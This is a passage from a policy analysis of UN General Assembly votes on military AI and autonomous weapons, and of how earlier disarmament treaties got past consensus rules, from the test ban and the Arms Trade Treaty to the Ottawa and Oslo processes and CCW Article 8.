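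Russia also questioned the cost of the exchanges, arguing that states could discuss military AI at no extra expense in the UN Disarmament Commission, a forum for general debate open to all UN members. The Secretary put the additional cost at about $78,000: $65,700 for interpretation and documents, $9,500 for staff travel and $2,400 for technicians. At the same meeting, the committee approved without a vote a permanent UN process on the security of information technology, which was expected to cost about $980,000 in 2026. Russia had helped initiate the working group that led to that process, so cost was probably not its main concern.

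The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were open to all states, the ICRC, academics, civil society and companies. The UN's disarmament office was to give the First Committee a factual summary in the autumn. Neither the resolution nor the summary commits anyone to a further meeting. After two years, the military AI track had produced one report and one round of talks, which is roughly where the autonomous weapons track stood in May 2025.

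### AI and nuclear command

The 2025 resolution on AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons received much less support. The committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the plenary vote was almost the same.

This is surprising at first sight, because Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed in November 2024 that a human being should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It is one of the few points about military AI on which the United States and China have agreed.

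The most likely explanation is that governments treated the draft as a nuclear text. Other resolutions that press nuclear-armed states on their weapons or doctrines received similar support that year. Examples listed by Reaching Critical Will include committee votes of 116-50-11 on reducing nuclear danger, 121-44-12 on the treaty banning nuclear weapons and 113-43-19 on nuclear disarmament. The votes in favour of these three were all within six of the AI text's 115, while the committee's other two AI drafts received 156 and 163.

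The subject also covers much more than the final decision to launch, because command and communication systems include the sensors and networks that leaders rely on to know whether an attack is under way. A government can promise that a person will give the order and still want AI to analyse the warning data. It is also unlikely to want the General Assembly examining some of its most secret equipment. Allies that rely on another country's nuclear weapons have a reason not to criticise its arrangements, even if they like the principle.

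Still, only eight states voted against this draft, compared with more than 40 against each of the three nuclear texts. Most governments that did not support it abstained, which suggests they were uneasy about the resolution but did not want to be seen opposing human control of nuclear weapons.

### Effects in New York

Some effects of the resolutions are clear because the Assembly ordered them. Resolutions 78/241 and 79/239 gave the Secretary-General the mandate to prepare the two reports. Assembly resolutions also mandated the consultations in May 2025 and the exchanges in June 2026.

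The resolutions have also given states outside the CCW a regular chance to speak and vote on autonomous weapons. When the committee adopted the first text in 2023, the delegate from Egypt, which is outside the CCW, argued that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill or harm people, according to United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Wider participation does not always help the sponsors, since Iran and North Korea, also outside the CCW, have abstained or voted against resolutions.

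The votes have created a public record that the Geneva talks cannot provide. It shows that five states opposed the 2026 text, that the United States changed sides and that India dropped its opposition.

### Pressure on Geneva

It is much harder to tell whether the resolutions have influenced the Geneva talks. The best evidence that they have comes from the countries that sponsored them. Of the seven countries that proposed negotiations on a CCW protocol in October 2026, six (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) had co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. Drafting and defending a text together each autumn may have made it easier for them to act together in Geneva. The group of states ready to negotiate on the rolling text also grew from 42 to more than 70 in the months after the 2025 vote.

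But these countries were already active in Geneva, and African states accounted for much of the growth in the group. The timing of other events is also a reason for caution. The Assembly asked the CCW parties in 2025 to complete the elements of an instrument, and the expert group adopted its report the following September, but the expert group already had a mandate to do that work by the end of 2026. Schialer circulated his draft mandate six days before the committee voted on L.37, so the vote cannot have prompted it.

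The most direct test came in November, when the CCW parties met in Geneva with 163 states on record in favour of advancing to negotiations. According to an Associated Press report in Arab News, the parties agreed to more talks without a firm commitment to rein in the weapons. The vote in New York may have given treaty supporters more leverage that week, and they might have achieved even less without it. It did not change the position of Russia, which had voted against the text and three weeks later reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" in Geneva.

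## How earlier treaties got past a consensus rule

The mandate agreed in November 2026 leaves every CCW party with a veto over rules on autonomous weapons until at least 2028. Since 1996, governments have completed five disarmament treaties after a body working by consensus produced either nothing or something that most of them thought too weak.

| Treaty | Where consensus failed | How states adopted it | Parties (approximate) | Among those outside |
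|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Conference on Disarmament | plenary vote, 158-3-5 | 178, but not in force | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Landmines, 1997 | CCW | conference outside the UN, no vote | 160 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | CCW | conference outside the UN, no vote | 110 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Arms trade, 2013 | UN conference | plenary vote, 154-3-23 | 115 | United States, Russia, India |
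| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Conference on Disarmament and reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | vote at a UN conference, 122-1-1 | more than 70 | all nine nuclear-armed states |

The earlier the supporters gave up consensus, the stronger the rules they could write and the fewer military powers took part.

### The test ban: voting on a finished text

The Conference on Disarmament is a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, separate from the CCW, and it also decides by consensus. By the summer of 1996 it had spent two and a half years on a treaty banning nuclear test explosions. India then blocked the conference from adopting the text or sending it to the General Assembly in New York. India objected that the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, and that it could not enter into force until 44 named states, including India, had ratified it.

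Australia put the same text to the General Assembly plenary without going through the First Committee. The plenary adopted it on 10 September 1996, with only India, Bhutan and Libya against, and states began signing two weeks later.

This rescued years of work in under a month. But Australia could not improve the text, because reopening one clause would have invited governments to reopen the rest. The clause requiring all 44 states to ratify therefore stayed in, and it has kept the treaty out of force for 30 years. Nine of the 44 ratifications are still lacking, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. The treaty has still had some influence. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and in the 25 years after that only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion.

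### The arms trade: consensus first, then a vote

The Arms Trade Treaty sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. It began with a 2006 General Assembly resolution that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and set up an expert group. The United States cast the only vote against. In 2009 it agreed to support negotiations if they ran by consensus, and the Assembly wrote that condition into the resolution convening a conference.

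The conference met in July 2012 and failed after the United States, followed by Russia and others, asked for more time. The Assembly called a second conference for March 2013, again to work by consensus, but also asked its president to report back as soon as possible after the closing date, which gave supporters a quick way to bring the text to a vote in the Assembly. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text on 28 March, and the Assembly's plenary adopted it on 2 April.

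Consensus kept the large exporters in the negotiations but weakened the text. For example, the treaty requires governments to assess exports of ammunition but not to report them. A government's position during the negotiations is a poor guide to whether it will join. The United States, which had insisted on consensus, voted for the treaty and signed it, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. China abstained in the vote but joined in 2020.

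### The nuclear ban: a conference that could vote from the start

The Conference on Disarmament has not negotiated a treaty since the test ban. It needs consensus even on its yearly programme of work, and when members did agree on one in 2009, they failed to carry it out. Reviews of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also require consensus, and the 2015 review ended without an agreed document.

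Meanwhile, states without nuclear weapons had been preparing an alternative. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear explosions, and 127 states backed a pledge to seek new law, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which studies earlier treaties as models for one on autonomous weapons. In December 2015 the Assembly set up a working group open to all members. The group could decide by vote, and in August 2016 it recommended treaty negotiations by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions.

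The First Committee approved a conference that October by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, and the plenary did so in December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, in resolution 71/258. The resolution placed the conference under the Assembly's rules of procedure, which allow voting. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the only vote against the treaty in July 2017, which would have been enough to block it under a consensus rule.

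Negotiators needed about four weeks of meetings and finished the treaty only seven months after the resolution. The treaty bans nuclear weapons outright and requires help for the victims of their use and testing. Human Rights Watch points out that the absence of the nuclear powers removed the opposition to ambitious provisions. None of those powers has joined since, so the treaty doesn't bind any state that has nuclear weapons.

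### Landmines and cluster munitions: leaving the UN

Both treaties followed disappointing CCW Review Conferences. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their protocol on landmines but did not ban them. The amended text, reprinted in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2004), prohibits anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find. It still allows armies to lay other anti-personnel mines by hand if the mines destroy and deactivate themselves, or if soldiers fence, mark and monitor the area. In 2006 the parties could agree only to "continue to address" the humanitarian problems of cluster munitions and similar weapons, according to a United Nations record of the conference.

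After the first failure, Canada brought 75 states that favoured a ban to Ottawa in October 1996, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Norway responded to the second failure by announcing its own process on the last day of the 2006 Review Conference. States adopted the landmine treaty less than a year after the Ottawa meeting, and the cluster munitions treaty 15 months after the first conference in Oslo.

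The organisers of the landmine and cluster munitions talks controlled who could negotiate. To take full part in the final landmine talks, a state had to endorse a declaration committing it to conclude a treaty that year, and others could attend only as observers. The cluster munitions process set a similar condition. Both final conferences could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, though neither had to. The organisers of the cluster munitions talks also kept their drafts free of competing wordings in square brackets, whereas the CCW included them in November 2026.

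The United States took part in the final landmine talks in Oslo, where it sought a geographical exception for Korea, changes to the definitions, and a delay before the treaty took effect. The other states refused, and the United States did not sign. Under a consensus rule, the other states would have had to choose between a ban with an exception and no treaty.

Even when no state has a veto, negotiators make concessions to powers absent from the talks. The cluster munitions treaty lets its members join military operations with states that still use the weapon, which mattered to American allies.

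### Do treaties influence states that stay out?

Human Rights Watch argues that these treaties influence even countries that have not joined, by attaching a stigma to the weapon. Writing in 2022, it said that many of the 47 countries outside the cluster munitions treaty that held stocks were phasing them out, and that no member had reportedly used the weapon since 2008. Members had destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions, and members of the landmine treaty more than 55 million mines. Commercial pressure also supports the argument, since Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped production in 2016.

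Sceptics reply, with good reason, that governments give up weapons they no longer want. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the landmine treaty. When a war made such weapons useful again, stigma did not stop governments from using or supplying them. Russia has used both anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed in 2024 to supply anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine belongs to the treaty banning them.

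The treaties are now losing members as well. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine said in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty, though the treaty does not provide for suspension.

Countries that joined the treaties did most of the stockpile destruction and mine clearance. The evidence that the treaties restrain other countries is much weaker. It is weakest for countries that expect to fight a war, which are also the countries most interested in autonomous weapons.

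### Waiting for a text to rescue

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could let the Geneva group work until 2028 and, if one or two states then block the result, take it to the General Assembly plenary, as Australia did with the test ban. This would do them the least political harm, because they could say they had given the CCW every chance. The 2013 vote on the arms trade is a second precedent.

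Following these precedents requires a finished text. In September 2026 the expert group agreed on elements for an instrument. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling them "not the ceiling" but "the floor". The elements are still some way short of treaty articles. Russia and the United States also know the precedents. A government that expects the majority to take a draft to the General Assembly has a reason to keep it full of brackets, which mark disputed wording, so that nobody has a finished text to take there. Any text settled enough to put to a vote will contain concessions made to Russia and the United States during the negotiations.

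### What a First Committee resolution would have to say

To open negotiations, a resolution would have to say that the Assembly "decides to convene" a conference for that purpose.

The CCW is itself a precedent, because it began with a General Assembly decision. In December 1977 the Assembly decided to convene a conference in 1979 "with a view to reaching agreements on prohibitions or restrictions" on specific conventional weapons, according to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980). The same resolution set up a preparatory conference. When the negotiators ran out of time in September 1979, the Assembly endorsed a second session, which finished the convention in October 1980. The preamble also states that the Assembly may examine whether to broaden the convention's prohibitions. This weakens Russia's complaint that the Assembly is intruding on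 the CCW's work.

The 1977 wording would not be enough today, since "agreements" could include voluntary ones. Resolution 71/258 is a better model. Adapted to autonomous weapons, it would need to settle:

- the product, a "legally binding instrument", and whether it should prohibit some weapons and regulate others;
- the starting text, most likely the elements of September 2026;
- the dates and place, with enough weeks to finish;
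- the rules of procedure, because a resolution that specified consensus would bring the veto back;
- the part that the ICRC, campaign groups and other observers may play.

It would also need a cost estimate and a budget review. The sponsors' next regular opportunity is in October 2027, so a conference is unlikely to begin before 2028, the final year of the Geneva mandate. They could move sooner by going straight to the plenary.

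States seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons should expect fewer votes for negotiations than the 163 they won in 2026. The plenary set up the working group on nuclear weapons in 2015 by 138 votes to 12, with 34 abstentions. A year later, the resolution to start negotiations still passed easily, but 25 fewer states voted for it and almost three times as many voted against.

### Article 8 of the CCW

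Article 8 of the CCW lets parties bypass its annual meetings. Any party may propose a new protocol at any time by writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the other parties for their views. If a majority (65 of the 128 parties) agrees, he must promptly convene a conference "to which all States shall be invited". In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this route as a fallback if the Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations.

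Sixty-six parties were ready to negotiate on the Geneva text, one more than the minimum. By the middle of the Review Conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Neither figure shows how many states would sign a letter that bypasses Russia and the United States. On the campaign's reading of the rule, a government that does not answer counts as a no.

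States outside the CCW, such as Egypt, would participate fully in the conference rather than as observers. To be bound by the protocol in the ordinary way, however, they would have to join the convention and accept at least one other protocol. The new protocol would enter into force six months after 20 states had accepted it. It would not require acceptance by specific countries, a requirement that has so far kept the test ban treaty from entering into force.

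The last step, adopting a protocol, is the weak point. Under Article 8, the conference "may agree" on protocols, which "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". The United Nations' *Provisional Rules of Procedure* (1979), which the original conference adopted, cover quorums, speeches and points of order but have no chapter on voting and set no majority for adopting a treaty. That conference's final report also mentions no vote on the convention. Russia could therefore argue that "the same manner" means consensus, and that a majority can call a conference but cannot adopt a protocol there.

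A reasonable reply is that the 1979 rules don't require consensus. Where a conference has no rule, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets a default of two thirds of the states present and voting. "The same manner" might also mean only that an international conference must adopt the text. But the wording is ambiguous enough that a determined opponent could spend the opening week disputing it, and the CCW has lost whole weeks to smaller disputes. Opponents could also argue that Article 8 covers new "categories" of weapon, while autonomy is a feature that many categories can have.

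An Article 8 conference is quicker to start than an Assembly conference and keeps the result inside the CCW, which should appeal to governments that insist on that forum. An Assembly conference is harder to obstruct once it opens, provided that the resolution convening it spells out the voting rule. If an Article 8 conference produced a text and then stalled over how to adopt it, supporters could still take that text to the Assembly plenary.

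### Who would leave and who would wait

Campaigners are the most impatient. Løvold concluded after the Review Conference that states serious about the problem would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots thinks starting negotiations matters more than where they take place, and that one year would be enough. Human Rights Watch was already calling in 2022 for a process outside the CCW, either independent or begun by the Assembly. It noted that the independent processes gave campaigners and survivors more access, while the nuclear ban conference shut them out of the closed meetings where states settled the final text.

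Governments have been more careful. In September 2026 Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said her country "stands ready to work with all states willing to move from deliberation to negotiation". Her offer would fit any of these routes, but in the same speech she asked the CCW to open the talks. India and Israel consider the CCW the right place, and Russia and the United States have no reason to give up a forum where they hold a veto.

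Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to go outside the CCW if it stays blocked. He thinks whether they do will depend on the talks in 2027 and 2028 and on their own political will. This is probably the most realistic forecast, because treaty supporters have just accepted a two-year mandate, and walking out in the first year would let Russia blame them for the mandate's failure.

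Waiting has drawbacks, though, and supporters do not have to choose between the CCW and another forum. Human Rights Watch notes that work elsewhere does not stop work in the CCW, whose parties in 2019 called the convention "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which leaves room for others. Canada and Norway also spent months gathering partners before anyone negotiated a treaty text. A group of states could do the same in 2027 while still attending the CCW meetings in Geneva.

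### Where the precedents stop helping

Inspectors can count landmines and engineers can blow them up, but autonomy is largely software, running on cameras and chips that also have civilian uses. A drone that needs a pilot to approve each target may choose its own after an update, and an inspector who examined it on the ground might see no difference. Weak verification does not rule out a treaty, since the landmine treaty relies mainly on its members' own reports. But a change to a drone's settings may leave no evidence, unlike a hidden minefield.

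A total ban is also unlikely. Even Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit only autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control or target people, and to regulate the rest. The Arms Trade Treaty is therefore a closer precedent than the bans, because it regulates a business that states consider legitimate. It is also less encouraging, because it took more than six years. Rules on how soldiers supervise a machine depend on details that the countries building the machines know best, so the absence of those countries would harm a treaty with such rules more than it harmed a simple ban.

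Autonomous weapons are "already a reality", according to ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and are spreading fast. Landmines and cluster munitions were already in use when states banned them, so being in use does not by itself prevent a ban. But many armies in 1997 could imagine doing without anti-personnel mines, whereas armies now are racing to acquire autonomy. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, whose government wants a treaty, told the September forum that rules must assure states that restraint "will not undermine their legitimate security interests". Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty because they no longer had that assurance.

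In the earlier campaigns, people who had lost limbs to mines and cluster munitions also lobbied delegates in person and could show what the weapons had done. Human Rights Watch credits them with keeping the talks focused on their humanitarian purpose. Victims of autonomous weapons may find it harder to give such evidence, because someone injured by a drone may never learn whether a person or a program chose the target.
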